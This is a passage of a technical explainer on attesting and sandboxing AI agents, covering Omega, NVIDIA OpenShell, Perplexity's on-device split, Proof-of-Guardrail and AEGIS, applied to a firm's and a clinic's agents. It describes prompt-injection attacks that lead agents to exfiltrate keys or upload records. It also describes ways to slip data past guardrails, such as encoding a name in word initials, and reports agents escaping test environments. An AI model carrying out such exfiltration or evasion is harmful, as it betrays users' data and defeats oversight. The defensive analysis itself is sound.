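A second proof shows that if the agent's report passes verification, a genuine instance computed the result with the requested code, model and policy, and the attacker has learned neither the request nor the result. Both proofs assume that the hardware's reports are sound, and the second also assumes a secure connection to the registry. The proofs cover only the protocol's design, so a programming error in the orchestrator could still break the guarantee.

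### One rule in the policy language

An identity shows the firm what is running, and the policy limits what that software may do. The agents' supplier writes a template, the user fills in values such as permitted servers, and Omega translates the completed template for Open Policy Agent, a widely used policy engine. This engine runs in the orchestrator, where the agents cannot inspect or bypass it.

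One of the rules that Bodea and colleagues give is meant to stop a shopping agent from buying the same thing twice:

`p :- endpointIs(s) ∧ isInList(s, servers_allowlist) ∧ functionIs("buy_item") ∧ le(numCalls("buy_item"), 1)`

The part before `:-` names the rule, and the part after it lists conditions joined by "and" (∧). The message must go to a server *s* on the list of permitted servers. It must call `buy_item`, which may be called at most once (`le` means "less than or equal to"). If any condition fails, the engine rejects the call and returns an error, which the model can use in its next step. Omega also blocks any tool that no rule permits.

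The firm could use the same approach to let the analyst query the fraud-scoring service once per case. Other conditions compare a function's arguments with a list or a text pattern, or ask the user for permission. A text pattern can catch an employee number in a fixed format but will probably miss a sentence describing that employee's debts in ordinary words, so the clinic's rule on de-identified text would still need a separate filter.

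A misspelt function name in `numCalls` could keep the count at zero and make the limit ineffective, but the faulty policy would still pass attestation every time.

### Results on MCPSecBench

Bodea and colleagues tested the policies with an adapted version of MCPSecBench, a set of attacks on agents that use MCP. They wrote attacks of five types, each with 20 user requests, background text and a malicious instruction. The agents could reach three servers whose simulated tools reported whether an agent had called them in a harmful way. The table shows average success rates over ten runs with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b.

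| Attack | Example | Success without policy | Success with policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration | Emailing the user's API keys to a stranger | 99.5% | 0% |
| Repeated tool call | Buying two guitars when the user asked for one | 90% | 0% |
| Forbidden resource | Reading a file that the instructions rule out | 100% | 0% |
| Privilege escalation | Calling a tool that reveals the user's credentials | 99.5% | 0% |
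| Disrupted task | Adding 1,000 dollars to a payment of 125 | 100% | 0%, with user confirmation |

The zeros show that the engine reliably applied the rules it had. But Bodea and colleagues wrote a matching policy for each attack, so the test provides little evidence about attacks that a policy's writer has not foreseen. The last result also depends on the user reading the amount before confirming the payment.

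Bodea and colleagues left impersonation out of this test because they expect Omega's design to prevent it. Forough and colleagues nevertheless describe the test as evidence that tool servers are easy to impersonate without attestation.

Blocking an attack did not always get the user's task done, so an attacker who cannot steal anything may still be able to stop the analyst from finishing its summaries. Without an attack, gpt-oss-120b made the correct tool call for 99 per cent of requests. The malicious instructions reduced this to 71.2 per cent, and the policy raised it to 81 per cent. For a much smaller model, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the rate fell from 76 to 18.3 per cent and recovered only to 27.3 per cent.

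Each policy check took about 40 milliseconds, compared with 1.67 seconds for a model request, which adds less than 2.5 per cent.

### Speed and density

The performance tests ran on a server with two 96-core AMD processors and one H100. The table compares Omega with a setup that gives each agent its own confidential virtual machine and also uses the GPU in confidential mode.

| Measure | Test conditions | Omega's result |
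|---|---|---|
| Start-up of an agent | Without Omega's trusted boot | About 0.1 s, 181 times faster |
| Memory | Many agents in parallel, each running an idle loop | 10.55 times less |
| Message between two agents | One round trip, shared memory against HTTP | 3 to 7 times faster |
| Messages along a chain of agents | Agents in the same machine | Up to 7.4 times faster |
| Web tasks | WebArena benchmark, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, time per turn | 5 to 20% faster |
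| Scheduling delay in the slowest 1% of cases | Simulation with 64 servers, 10,000 agents and about a million requests | About 20 times shorter |

Omega gains most when starting agents, because a new agent needs no firmware or operating system of its own. The gain shrinks as a task takes more turns and the model's own work takes up most of the time. In the paper's measurements, Omega reduces communication delays by a factor of 3 to 7.4, below the factor of more than ten claimed in the introduction.

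Omega was 36 per cent slower per turn than ordinary containers, which share an operating system and offer no protection from the cloud operator. Part of the difference arises because the GPU ran without confidential mode in the container test. The timings exclude the hashing of Omega's components.

A more serious limitation is that Bodea and colleagues ran all these tests without trusted boot and without the three privilege levels, which the prototype does not yet implement. They measured a switch between levels at about 0.01 milliseconds and counted how often agents would trigger one, which gave an estimated overhead of 0.005 to 0.03 per cent of the total time. This suggests that the levels would hardly slow Omega down. However, nobody has yet attacked an Omega machine that has them, and the policy results depend on the separation between agents and the policy engine.

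### What Omega assumes about its components

Omega treats models, adapters, tools and other agents as untrusted until it has validated them. Bodea and colleagues then assume that a validated component "behaves according to its attested measurement", and they do not defend against its later compromise.

This assumption is reasonable for a small program that someone has reviewed, but much weaker for a language model, because a hash of the model's billions of parameters is almost no help in predicting its answers. Bodea and colleagues name model attestation as Omega's defence against backdoors in a model. Attestation detects substitution, such as a tampered copy in place of the supplier's original. If the original contains a backdoor, it still passes attestation, and only the sandbox and the policy limit the damage.

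AEGIS, a system for agents on high-performance computing clusters, instead attests what an agent does (*Attestation is All You Need*, 2026). It derives limits from the job an agent is permitted to do and attests whether the agent's observed actions stay within them. It also looks for connections between the actions of different agents. This could matter to the firm because a leak may take two steps that each look harmless. For example, the retrieval agent fetches a payroll file, as its rules allow, and the analyst then puts figures from it into a permitted request to the fraud-scoring service. Omega's engine checks messages individually, so it may pass both. AEGIS could catch the combination if its limits cover it, but it would also pass an attack that stays within all the limits.

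Omega's threat model also excludes physical, side-channel and denial-of-service attacks. Protection against physical attacks therefore depends on the data centre's security, as in MITRE's threat model.

Side channels are a greater concern in Omega than in a machine with one agent, because Omega is designed to run agents that do not trust each other on the same processor. These agents often share a model service that batches their requests together. A malicious agent might learn something about the others from changes in response time. Forough and colleagues give Omega partial credit for side-channel resistance, which is generous given that the Omega paper rules such attacks out of scope.

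Putting many agents in one machine also makes an outage more disruptive, because an operator who pauses that machine stops the analyst, the retrieval agent and the orchestrator together.

### Agents in different machines

Not every partner will agree to run its agent in the firm's virtual machine. Suppose a subsidiary hosts the retrieval agent in its own cloud, on an Intel processor with TDX, and the fraud-scoring company also runs its service in an enclave. A request then goes from the analyst to the retrieval agent and on to the fraud-scoring service. Forough and colleagues call combining the evidence from such a chain "compound attestation" and count it among the field's open problems.

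The first difficulty is that AMD and Intel use different formats and certificates, and the analyst's machine has to handle both. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes CrossGuard, Patil's design for AI systems spread over several clouds. CrossGuard lets AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX enclaves attest to each other without shared trust infrastructure. It also binds each agent's identity to its enclave in a record on a blockchain, a ledger that many parties keep jointly.

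At each hop, this establishes that the agent on the other side runs in a genuine enclave of a known type and matches its public record. Each side presumably still has to trust the signing keys of the other side's chip maker. The record shows what someone registered earlier, so the receiving side also needs a fresh check. Otsuka and colleagues give no test results for CrossGuard. They note that it appeared in a journal with the same name as a former Elsevier journal but no connection to it. The design therefore needs independent examination before anyone relies on it.

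*TrustMee* (2026) proposes a simpler way to handle different evidence formats. The evidence comes with a signed program for checking it, and a general-purpose verifier confirms the signature and runs the program. The verifier then needs no chip-specific code, but its owner has to decide whose signature to accept on the checking program, and a bad choice would let forged evidence through.

Even with perfect translation between vendors, trust does not pass automatically along the chain. Let *V*(*X*, *Y*) mean that *Y*'s evidence has satisfied *X*'s policy. With *A* for the analyst, *B* for the retrieval agent and *C* for the fraud-scoring service,

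*V*(*A*, *B*) ∧ *V*(*B*, *C*) ⇏ *V*(*A*, *C*)

One reason is that *A* and *B* may apply different standards. The subsidiary might accept firmware that the firm rejects as outdated. *B* may also have checked *C* before *C* changed its software. And if *A* never sees *C*'s evidence, it has only *B*'s claim to have checked *C*, which is weak evidence if someone has compromised *B* since *B*'s own attestation.

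The firm could ask for more. The analyst could send its nonce along the whole chain, and the retrieval agent could include a hash of the service's evidence in its own signed report:

*E*(*B*) = Sign(*K*(*B*); *m*(*B*), *p*(*B*), *n*, *H*(*E*(*C*)))

If the analyst also receives *E*(*C*), it can check both machines against the firm's policy. Omega does the same on a small scale when it includes the hash of the GPU's report in the processor's report. In longer chains, each hop adds delay, and every company has to reveal details of its software to customers further up. According to Forough and colleagues, no current enclave technology supports such chains natively, and nobody has proposed a complete method that also covers revocation and the limits of each agent's authority.

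Those limits matter because evidence about code does not show what the code has permission to do. Otsuka and colleagues describe the principle of scope attenuation, under which each agent may pass on only part of the authority it received. If *S* stands for the set of permitted actions, then

*S*(*C*) ⊆ *S*(*B*) ⊆ *S*(*A*)

If the analyst has permission to read an employee's file and request a fraud score, the retrieval agent should get only the right to look up certain records, and the fraud-scoring service only the right to assess one transaction. OAuth, the common standard for delegating access on the web, handles the first delegation well. For later delegations, Otsuka and colleagues find no protocol in production that can prove which person authorised which agent to take which action. Companies also lack a shared vocabulary for comparing permissions, so a server often cannot check whether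 a request exceeds what the first agent was allowed to delegate. Even a complete chain of permissions would not prove that the request still reflects what the user wanted.

The connection to tools has a similar gap. As Forough and colleagues explain, an MCP server can claim any permissions, and the protocol gives the agent no way to verify the claim. An extension called AttestMCP adds proof of a server's capabilities and authenticates its messages. Proving that the server also runs in an enclave requires a standard that does not yet exist.

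Copies of the retrieval agent all have the same measurement, so the analyst cannot tell from a matching hash which copy it is talking to. Otsuka and colleagues warn that copies with the same credentials could impersonate one another in a delegation chain or cast multiple votes in joint decisions. Tying each credential to one enclave makes this harder, but they do not consider the problem solved.

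After an incident, the firm would also have to piece together three logs. Omega's log covers its own machine, while the subsidiary and the fraud-scoring company keep theirs in whatever form they choose. Forough and colleagues describe BlockA2A, a proposal that puts audit records from several organisations on a blockchain, though it does not guarantee that every agent executed its task correctly.

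For now, the firm can demand evidence directly from each machine that will receive employee data and refuse any further delegation. It can also reduce what the last hop could leak. If the fraud-scoring service needs only an amount, a date and a random case number, the analyst doesn't need to send the employee's name beyond the first machine.

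## One policy applied on laptops and in the cloud: NVIDIA OpenShell

Omega enforces a policy inside one cloud machine, but the clinic's policy has to hold on both its office server and the rented machine that hosts the enclave agent. OpenShell, an open-source program from NVIDIA, can run agents under the same kind of rules on a laptop, an office server or a cloud cluster. Since September 2026 it has been part of the Open Agent Safety Platform, which NVIDIA (2026) introduced after several AI laboratories reported that agents had escaped from their test environments.

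### What a shared policy requires

Both machines need the same version of the rules, and each needs an enforcement point that its agent cannot alter. The clinic also needs a way to revoke a permission, for instance when it learns that a search service leaks queries.

Revocation has to succeed on both machines because the agents pass text to each other. If *D*(L) is the set of outside services that the local policy permits, and *D*(E) the set that the enclave's policy permits, text from the records can reach any service in

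*D*(L) ∪ *D*(E)

Removing the leaky service from one set is not enough as long as it remains in the other.

### How OpenShell confines an agent

OpenShell puts each agent in a sandbox and pairs it with a supervisor that checks the agent's outgoing requests. A gateway stores the policies and delivers them to the supervisors. NVIDIA (2026) lists a fourth component, the policy prover, which checks whether a policy's permissions stay within limits the organisation defined.

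NVIDIA's descriptions of the supervisor differ. The October overview describes it as running completely separately from the sandbox, while the developer guide places it inside each sandbox workload, where it starts the agent as a restricted child process. In both descriptions it runs outside the agent's process, so a planted instruction that misleads the model cannot switch it off. But an agent that exploited a flaw in the operating system could probably reach a supervisor in the same sandbox more easily than one outside it.

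The table summarises the controls in NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*.

| Area | How OpenShell enforces the rules | When the rules can change |
|---|---|---|
| Files | The Linux kernel blocks every path that the policy does not list | Only in a new sandbox |
| Processes | The agent runs without administrator rights, and the kernel blocks dangerous system calls | Only in a new sandbox |
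| Network | All connections go through a proxy, which refuses any destination that the policy does not list | While the agent runs |
| Credentials | The agent holds placeholders, and OpenShell inserts the real keys into approved requests | While the agent runs |
| Model requests | The proxy intercepts requests to the address `inference.local` and sends them to a model that the operator has chosen | While the agent runs |

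The choice of model determines whether a prompt stays on the office server. At OpenShell's launch, NVIDIA described a "privacy router" that keeps sensitive context with local open models and uses models such as Claude and GPT only when policy allows. In the security guide, an operator sets the route with a separate command, and the proxy handles model requests before it evaluates the network policy. The policy file has no field for the route, so two machines could have identical policy files while one sends its prompts to another company's model. NVIDIA's overview of the 0.1 releases instead names provider profiles and network policies as the controls on model traffic, so the clinic should check which mechanism its version uses.

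### A policy for the clinic

The clinic's two rules restrict records to approved enclaves and outside tools to de-identified text. A shortened policy, written with the fields in NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference*, could look like this:

```yaml
version: 1
filesystem_policy:
  read_only: [/usr, /lib, /etc, /clinic/appeal]
  read_write: [/tmp]
landlock:
  compatibility: hard_requirement
network_policies:
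  records_to_enclave:
    endpoints:
      - host: enclave.example.com
        port: 443
        tls: skip
    binaries:
      - path: /usr/local/bin/attested-client
  guideline_search:
    endpoints:
      - host: guidelines.example.org
        port: 443
        path: /mcp
        protocol: mcp
        enforcement: enforce
        rules:
          - allow: {method: initialize}
          - allow: {method: notifications/initialized}
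          - allow: {method: tools/call, tool: search_guidelines}
    binaries:
      - path: /usr/local/bin/appeal-agent
network_middlewares:
  deidentify:
    middleware: clinic-deidentifier
    order: 10
    on_error: fail_closed
    endpoints:
      include: ["guidelines.example.org"]
```

OpenShell cannot enforce either rule on its own. For the records rule, the policy can name the enclave's address, but it has no field for the enclave's measurement. The clinic therefore needs its own program, called `attested-client`, to check the enclave's evidence before sending anything. Only this program may connect to the enclave.

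The line `tls: skip` is necessary because OpenShell's proxy normally decrypts HTTPS traffic to inspect it, then encrypts it again. Without the line, the client would receive the proxy's key instead of the enclave's, and the channel binding would fail. With it, the proxy passes the encrypted connection through to the enclave, but OpenShell can no longer inspect what the client sends.

For the rule about outside tools, OpenShell can limit which tools an agent calls over MCP, but unlike Omega's policy engine, it can't yet check the arguments. The clinic has to supply a filter, here `clinic-deidentifier`, that removes names and similar details from each search. If the filter fails, `fail_closed` stops the request.

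Both machines load the same file. The next table follows an allowed and a refused request on each.

| Machine | Request | What OpenShell checks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office server | `attested-client` connects to the enclave to deliver the records | Address, port and program match an entry | Allowed, with the content unread |
| Office server | Following a planted instruction, the agent tries to upload the records to a file-sharing site | No entry lists the site | Refused, but an operator sees the request and could approve it |
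| Enclave | The agent calls `search_guidelines` | Address, port, program, MCP method and tool name all match | Allowed, after the filter has removed identifying details |
| Enclave | The agent calls `email_report` on the same server | The tool is not on the list | Refused, with an error message to the agent |

The last refusal depends on the line `enforcement: enforce`. Without that line, the email would have gone out, because by default OpenShell logs a request that breaks the rules for an inspected service and forwards it anyway. NVIDIA recommends testing the rules in this default mode before switching to enforcement.

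The line `hard_requirement` also replaces a weaker default, under which a sandbox on a Linux kernel too old for the file controls starts anyway and only reports the problem. With that default, an old office server and a new cloud machine could load the same policy file, but only the cloud machine would protect the records directory.

### When the two machines hold different versions

According to the developer guide, a gateway can run on the user's machine or a nearby host and create sandboxes locally, or run in a cloud cluster and create them there. A clinic that uses both would probably have to send each new policy version to two gateways. NVIDIA suggests keeping policy files in Git, which records who changed what and when. NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies* explains that the update command reports whether a policy has loaded or failed validation. The clinic should treat an update as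 complete only after the policy has loaded in both places.

Suppose version 7 permits a guideline search that leaks queries, and the clinic removes it in version 8. The office server loads version 8 within seconds. The enclave's supervisor cannot reach its gateway, so it keeps the last working configuration, as the developer guide specifies, and the enclave agent keeps using the search. The filter still removes names, but the queries show the service which treatments the clinic is asking about. The local agent receives an ordinary draft that contains no sign of the leak.

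This behaviour keeps agents running through a short network fault. It also lets a hostile cloud operator delay a revocation by blocking traffic from the gateway while leaving the route to the search service open. A permission that expires after time *T* unless the gateway renews it would limit the delay to *T*, but any outage longer than *T* would also stop legitimate searches. Short-lived credentials could have a similar effect if the search service requires them. IBM says that HashiCorp Vault, which can issue such credentials, works with OpenShell, according to Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents*.

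Changing the file rules takes longer because the clinic has to destroy the sandbox and create a new one. Until both sandboxes have been replaced, the two machines can have the same network rules but different file rules.

Approvals can also make sandbox policies differ. When an agent requests an unlisted address, an operator can approve it, and NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor* describes how the agent can propose a narrow rule change itself. The approved address stays in the policy until someone destroys that sandbox. NVIDIA's *Which agent sandbox enforces individual least-privilege policies per agent* (2026) explains that sandboxes do not share policies, so an approval on the office server does not change the rules in the enclave.

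The policy prover offers a way to tolerate small differences. If *A*(L) and *A*(E) are the actions that the two policies permit, the clinic can require

*A*(L) ⊆ *C* and *A*(E) ⊆ *C*

where *C* is a common ceiling that excludes, for example, every service without a contract to protect patient data. NVIDIA's *OpenShell* states that the prover either confirms that a policy stays within such a boundary or identifies a specific action that exceeds it. In NVIDIA's own test, Biometric Update reports, OpenShell rejected a faulty policy that an AI reviewer had mistakenly approved, before it took effect.

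### When an administrator edits the rules

OpenShell prevents the agent from changing the policy, but an administrator of the office server still can, most simply by loading a new policy through the gateway. An administrator could also replace the supervisor or put a different program at the path of `attested-client`. OpenShell records a program's hash when the program first uses the network and rejects later copies with a different hash, but it accepts any copy the first time.

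After any of these changes, the local agent might send records to an unapproved machine. The enclave agent would not see that traffic. It would receive the same requests as before, over a valid connection.

An administrator who also has access to the enclave's gateway, or malware that steals the administrator's credentials, can change the enclave agent's network rules. This would undo the protection of giving the enclave agent its own copy of the policy. The security guide describes how the gateway and the supervisor authenticate their connection, but it does not describe signing the policy with a key kept elsewhere. Until recently, a gateway could run without authentication. Agent Security Index's *NVIDIA OpenShell*, an entry in a directory of security products, notes that version 0.1.6, from 27 October 2026, will not start without it.

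The cloud operator must not control the enclave's gateway either. If the gateway runs on an ordinary machine in the operator's data centre, the operator could let the records be sent to a new destination without reading the enclave's memory.

### Whether one agent can verify the other's policy

OpenShell can return the policy in force with a version number and a hash. A program with access to both gateways could use these to compare the two policies before each appeal, which would reveal a failed update or a forgotten approval. The comparison would not reveal deception, because a dishonest administrator can alter the software that reports the hash so that it returns the approved one.

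Neither the policy reference nor the security guide describes attestation of the policy in force. Running OpenShell in a confidential virtual machine would not solve this by itself, because the policy arrives after the launch measurement. The clinic would have to extend the supervisor so that it includes a hash of the current policy, *H*(π), in the value that binds the connection:

*E* = Sign(*K*; *m*, *p*, *n*, *c*), with *c* = (*H*(*Y*), *H*(π))

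Here *Y* is the enclave's public key for the connection, and the other symbols are defined as before. The local agent could then refuse to send records if *H*(π) does not match the hash of the approved policy. It would need a new report after each policy change. A matching hash would show only which rules the supervisor had loaded. Showing that the supervisor applied them to a particular search would take separate signed evidence.

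In the other direction, the enclave agent would need attestation from the office server, but most local machines lack the hardware for it. Red Hat is working with NVIDIA to integrate OpenShell into its AI platform. It also offers confidential containers as a technology preview, but presents the two as separate features.

Sentry, the other main part of the Open Agent Safety Platform, monitors agents from a separate NVIDIA network processor, BlueField-4, and can quarantine an agent that crosses its limits. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026) notes that Sentry requires supported hardware, and a clinic's office server is unlikely to have it. Infosecurity Magazine describes Sentry as an optional layer. In a cloud, Sentry can help an honest operator contain a misbehaving agent, but the operator would normally own the BlueField-4 processor, so Sentry gives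 the clinic no independent evidence about the operator.

### Trend Micro's criticism

Trend Micro, a security company, praises OpenShell for enforcing rules outside the agent's process but argues that it is "completely blind" to what happens between agents. If a policy permits one agent to contact another's MCP server, OpenShell passes the message on without checking its meaning. A compromised agent can then mislead the next one through an approved connection. Trend Micro also says that NemoClaw, the NVIDIA package that includes OpenShell, has no defence against false information planted in an agent's memory. It adds that nothing proves cryptographically that the model in the sandbox is the one the organisation approved.

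According to NVIDIA's current policy reference, which does not mention Trend Micro, OpenShell can now read MCP requests and allow or refuse individual tools. This addresses part of the first objection, because approving an address no longer has to mean approving every tool there. However, OpenShell accepts any arguments to an approved tool and does not parse the server's replies for policy enforcement. It would therefore let through a false diagnosis sent to an approved tool, or an instruction hidden in a guideline that the server returns.

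*NVIDIA OpenShell Secures the Agent. Who Governs the Fleet?*, by the network-security vendor Tigera, says that NVIDIA's technical documentation explicitly leaves agents' identity, communication between agents, and communication between sandboxes out of scope. An integration with IBM's Agent Identity has since filled part of this gap. According to Biometric Update, it records both the person who gave an order and the agent that carried it out. For the clinic, that would show which doctor's request led to a search, but not whether the records behind the request were true.

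The objections about memory and models apply to the clinic as well. OpenShell can stop an enclave agent from sending stored notes to an unknown address, but it cannot detect a false note that someone inserted a month ago. Measuring the model separately, as Omega does, would address the third objection.

### Perplexity keeps the confidential part on a Mac

All the clinic's arrangements so far send records to an enclave. On 1 September 2026, the AI company Perplexity introduced an alternative for its agent, Computer. *Your files stay put* (Nuñez, 2026) explains that a large cloud model divides a task into parts and gives those that involve private files to a smaller model on the user's Mac. Web research and difficult reasoning stay in the cloud. In one demonstration, a lawyer's Mac revised a brief using privileged files while the cloud agent searched public case law. Perplexity says the Mac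 sent out only anonymised legal questions.

Several parties influence what counts as confidential. The cloud model proposes how to divide the work between the Mac and the cloud. Before anything leaves the Mac, a classifier called Privacy Gate checks for names, addresses, account numbers and secrets. If it finds any, the user chooses whether to share that part or process it locally. In a company, administrators can set one sensitivity policy for everyone and review a record of what left each device. Perplexity trained the classifier that screens this data and also receives the cloud part of each task.

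OpenShell's network rules are based mainly on a request's destination, whereas Privacy Gate checks the content of the text, which is harder to judge. A rare disease, a small town and a date of surgery may together identify a patient without a name or account number. An anonymised legal question may reveal the argument a lawyer plans to make.

Whoever sets the classifier's threshold also decides how to weigh privacy against quality. Let *q* be the probability that a passage is confidential, *H* the harm if it leaks and *G* the loss from using the weaker local model. On average, the passage should stay on the Mac if

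*q* × *H* > *G*

If the clinic considers a leak 200 times as bad as a poorer paragraph in the appeal, it should keep every passage with a probability above 0.5 per cent. The model's supplier, which wants good results, might choose a higher threshold, although the patient would bear most of the harm from a leak. If each decision is left to the user, staff who see dozens of warnings a day will probably approve some without reading them.

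The clinic can also correct one kind of error more easily than the other. If the classifier wrongly marks a guideline search as confidential, the Mac handles it less well, but someone can repeat the search in the cloud. If the classifier misses a diagnosis, the text reaches the cloud, where only the provider's promises or an enclave can still protect it. If someone notices the mistake, the record of what left the Mac would help the clinic work out which patient to inform.

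## Proving that a policy check ran: Proof-of-Guardrail

The company that supplies the clinic's enclave agent may promise that every guideline search passes through a de-identification filter. The clinic cannot verify this, because it receives only the finished draft, which may look the same with or without the filter. The company could skip the filter to save time, or misconfigure it without noticing. It is also unlikely to open its whole agent to inspection, since the standing instructions are a trade secret.

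*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes how a company can attach signed evidence to each answer that a particular open-source guardrail was running, without revealing the agent. The paper uses "guardrail" for any check on an agent's tool calls or answers, whether it follows fixed rules or relies on another model's judgement. A related method, attestable audits, proves that a model has passed a set of safety tests. Proof-of-Guardrail instead covers individual answers, and a developer can adopt a new guardrail without repeating an audit.

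### A public wrapper around a private agent

The enclave runs a wrapper program, *f*, whose source code is public. It contains the guardrail, *g*, and its settings. The developer's agent, *A*, stays private. An exchange works as follows:

1. The developer starts *f* in an enclave, and the TEE computes its measurement, *m*.
2. *f* loads *A*. Because *A* arrives after the measurement, the evidence reveals nothing about it.
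3. The user sends a request, *x*. *f* runs the agent, applies *g* to its inputs, tool calls and output, and obtains the response *r*.
4. *f* computes *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*) and asks the TEE to sign it together with the measurement: σ = Sign(*K*; *m*, *d*).
5. The user checks the signature against the platform's published certificate, compares *m* with the value computed from the public source code, and hashes *x* and *r* to check *d*.

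The evidence is useful because anyone can read the source code and confirm that an answer has to pass through *g* before *f* returns it. The TEE itself cannot identify a guardrail. Like Proof-of-Guardrail, AgenTEE loads an agent's private code after the measurement, so the measurement does not identify the policy check if the check is part of that code. Proof-of-Guardrail puts the check in the measured part, so the agent can stay secret without hiding the check.

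Jin and colleagues do not try to hide *x* and *r* from the developer, who in their examples runs the agent on a public chat platform. The clinic does need to hide them, so it would have to combine the proof with an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave, and check that the wrapper does not copy records elsewhere.

The value *d* also covers the wrong texts for the clinic's purpose. It contains the request and the finished draft, but the de-identification rule concerns the searches that the agent sends in between. The wrapper could include these searches, *q*₁ to *q*ₖ, in the form in which they left the enclave:

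*d* = Hash(*x*, *q*₁, …, *q*ₖ, *r*)

If the clinic also receives the list of searches, it can check that the wrapper signed that list and look for patients' names itself.

### Tests on Amazon's cloud

The prototype runs OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, in an Amazon Nitro Enclave. The agent can reach a language model only through a small server inside the enclave, which applies the guardrail to everything that passes through. Amazon's hypervisor isolates and measures the enclave, so users have to trust Amazon to do this correctly. For the clinic, that would put the cloud operator back inside the trusted computing base.

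Jin and colleagues tested two guardrails. Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, classifies requests and answers as safe or unsafe. Loki extracts factual claims from an answer and checks them by searching the web. The agent used GPT-5.1. The table shows average times on two public datasets, ToxicChat for safety and FacTool-KBQA for facts.

| Step | In the enclave | Without an enclave | Added time |
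|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 0.55 s | 0.42 s | 29.7% |
| Writing the answer, ToxicChat | 2.83 s | 2.05 s | 38.0% |
| Loki check | 20.4 s | 16.0 s | 27.8% |
| Writing the answer, FacTool-KBQA | 2.41 s | 1.93 s | 24.8% |
| Signing the evidence | 0.10 s | None | |
| Verification by the user | 0.005 s | None | |

The paper reports an average overhead of 34 per cent. Adding the times for the check, the answer and the signature gives an overhead of 41 per cent for the safety test and 28 per cent for the fact test, which is consistent with that average. The times varied widely between requests, no doubt partly because outside services ran the models. Attestation itself takes little time, and Jin and colleagues attribute most of the delay to encryption and to the network proxies inside the enclave.

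The machine with the enclave cost 19.2 cents an hour, while a typical machine that can run OpenClaw without an enclave cost about one cent. That is 18.5 times as much, or about 140 dollars a month instead of 8. It costs more mainly because the enclave has to hold a Linux kernel and all of the guardrail's software in memory. A clinic that already rents a large machine for its model would see a much smaller relative increase.

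Jin and colleagues tested the verification by changing a line of the guardrail's code ten times, a random byte of the evidence a hundred times and the response a hundred times. Verification failed every time. So the prototype detects simple tampering, but none of these tests tried to break into the wrapper or deceive the guardrail.

The prototype also called every model through an outside service, including Llama Guard. The evidence therefore covers the code that sends a text to Llama Guard and acts on the result, but not Llama Guard itself. The service could replace the model without changing *m*. Jin and colleagues suggest fixing the service's certificate in the wrapper, which would confirm the service's identity, and leave the user to decide whether to trust it. A de-identification filter cannot work this way, because the wrapper would have to send text that may contain a patient's name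 to another company for checking. The clinic's filter has to run inside the enclave, and the measured times do not cover that arrangement.

### An attested answer on Telegram

Jin and colleagues also ran the agent as a chatbot on Telegram. In their example, a user asks whether to put $20,000 in savings into a new cryptocurrency and requests an attested answer. The agent advises against it and adds a short summary of the evidence. A special command then returns the full signed document.

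This version leaves the request out of *d* and signs only the response. A dishonest developer could therefore present an attested "no" to one question as the answer to another. Signing the request as well prevents this, and a clinic could include a random number in each request to ensure the evidence is new.

The agent's summary contains the words "tee_verified: true", but a language model can write those words without any enclave, so only the signed document counts as evidence. In the printed example, the signed response starts "No. Do not put the whole", while the chat reply has "You should not put the entire" after "No." The example may be an edited version of the real conversation, but a user who found such a difference in practice would have to reject the proof. Few people would compare a chat message with a signed file word by word unless software did it for them.

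### What the proof does not show

Jin and colleagues warn against interpreting or advertising proof of a guardrail as proof of safety. One reason is that guardrails make mistakes, and the signed evidence can be valid even when they do. In their tests, Llama Guard 3 missed 46 per cent of unsafe content (recall 0.54), and 41 per cent of the content it flagged was safe (precision 0.59). Loki missed 19 per cent of the non-factual items and wrongly flagged 39 per cent of the factual ones.

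A developer can also exploit the guardrail's mistakes deliberately. Since the guardrail has to be open source, the developer can test different wordings in private until one passes. Jin and colleagues describe a financial news agent that misleads its users with a valid proof attached. In the clinic's case, the supplier could write instructions that make the agent encode a patient's name in the first letters of the words in an innocent-looking search. The clinic wouldn't see these instructions, because they would be in the part of the agent that is kept private to protect the supplier's work.

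The wrapper may have flaws. If the private agent can run arbitrary commands inside the enclave, it may be able to bypass the guardrail after the measurement without changing *m*. Jin and colleagues recommend limiting the late-loaded part to prompts and other non-executable text. That restriction would suit an agent whose tools are all in the public wrapper, but it would exclude a supplier whose trade secret is in its code.

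The Proof-of-Guardrail paper also advises users to demand proof of a guardrail that experts consider best practice, because most people cannot judge a guardrail from its source code. The clinic therefore needs separate evidence for its choice of filter, such as tests on real referral letters. Error rates from a chatbot safety filter do not show how many names a de-identification filter will miss.

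### Four claims about one filter

A statement such as "we de-identify every search" combines four claims, and attestation supports them to different degrees.

| Claim | In the clinic's case | What attestation can show |
|---|---|---|
| The check was installed | The enclave's image contains the approved filter | This directly, if the measurement covers the filter and its settings |
| It ran on this message | The filter processed this particular search | This, if the measured code sends every search through the filter and signs a hash that includes this one |
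| Its verdict was obeyed | The filter found a name, and the search left without it or did not leave | This, if the same measured code carries out the verdict and the agent has no other way out |
| Its verdict was right | The filter found everything that could identify the patient | Nothing |

An ordinary launch measurement is evidence only that the check was installed. Proof-of-Guardrail extends the evidence to individual messages, because *f* both runs the check and requests the signature. Whether the verdict is enforced depends on what *f* does next. A wrapper can run the check, log a warning and send the search anyway. Someone therefore has to read the source code, and the measurement has to include the settings that determine whether the wrapper warns or blocks. OpenShell's default mode, for example, reports certain forbidden requests but still forwards them.

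No signature can make a wrong verdict right. Suppose the clinic's agent sends 200 searches a month, 30 of them contain identifying details, and the filter catches 95 per cent of these. On average

30 × (1 − 0.95) = 1.5

searches a month would still identify a patient, each with valid proof that the filter had run and that the wrapper had followed its verdict. A search about "a lighthouse keeper, 47, with Fabry disease" could be one of them. To reduce that number, the clinic has to improve the filter, send fewer searches or choose a service that it would trust with the occasional mistake.

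### Checking actions instead of messages: AEGIS

A filter examines only the traffic that reaches it. AEGIS, the system for computing clusters described in *Attestation is All You Need*, monitors the agent's actions from the operating system and could detect it reading the raw records and connecting to an unknown address. It relies on a profile of each job that lists the permitted files, network addresses, tools, data volumes and exchanges with other agents. A person can write the profile, or a language model can derive it from the task description. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the job's number in the cluster's scheduler, so an attacker cannot substitute a more permissive one.

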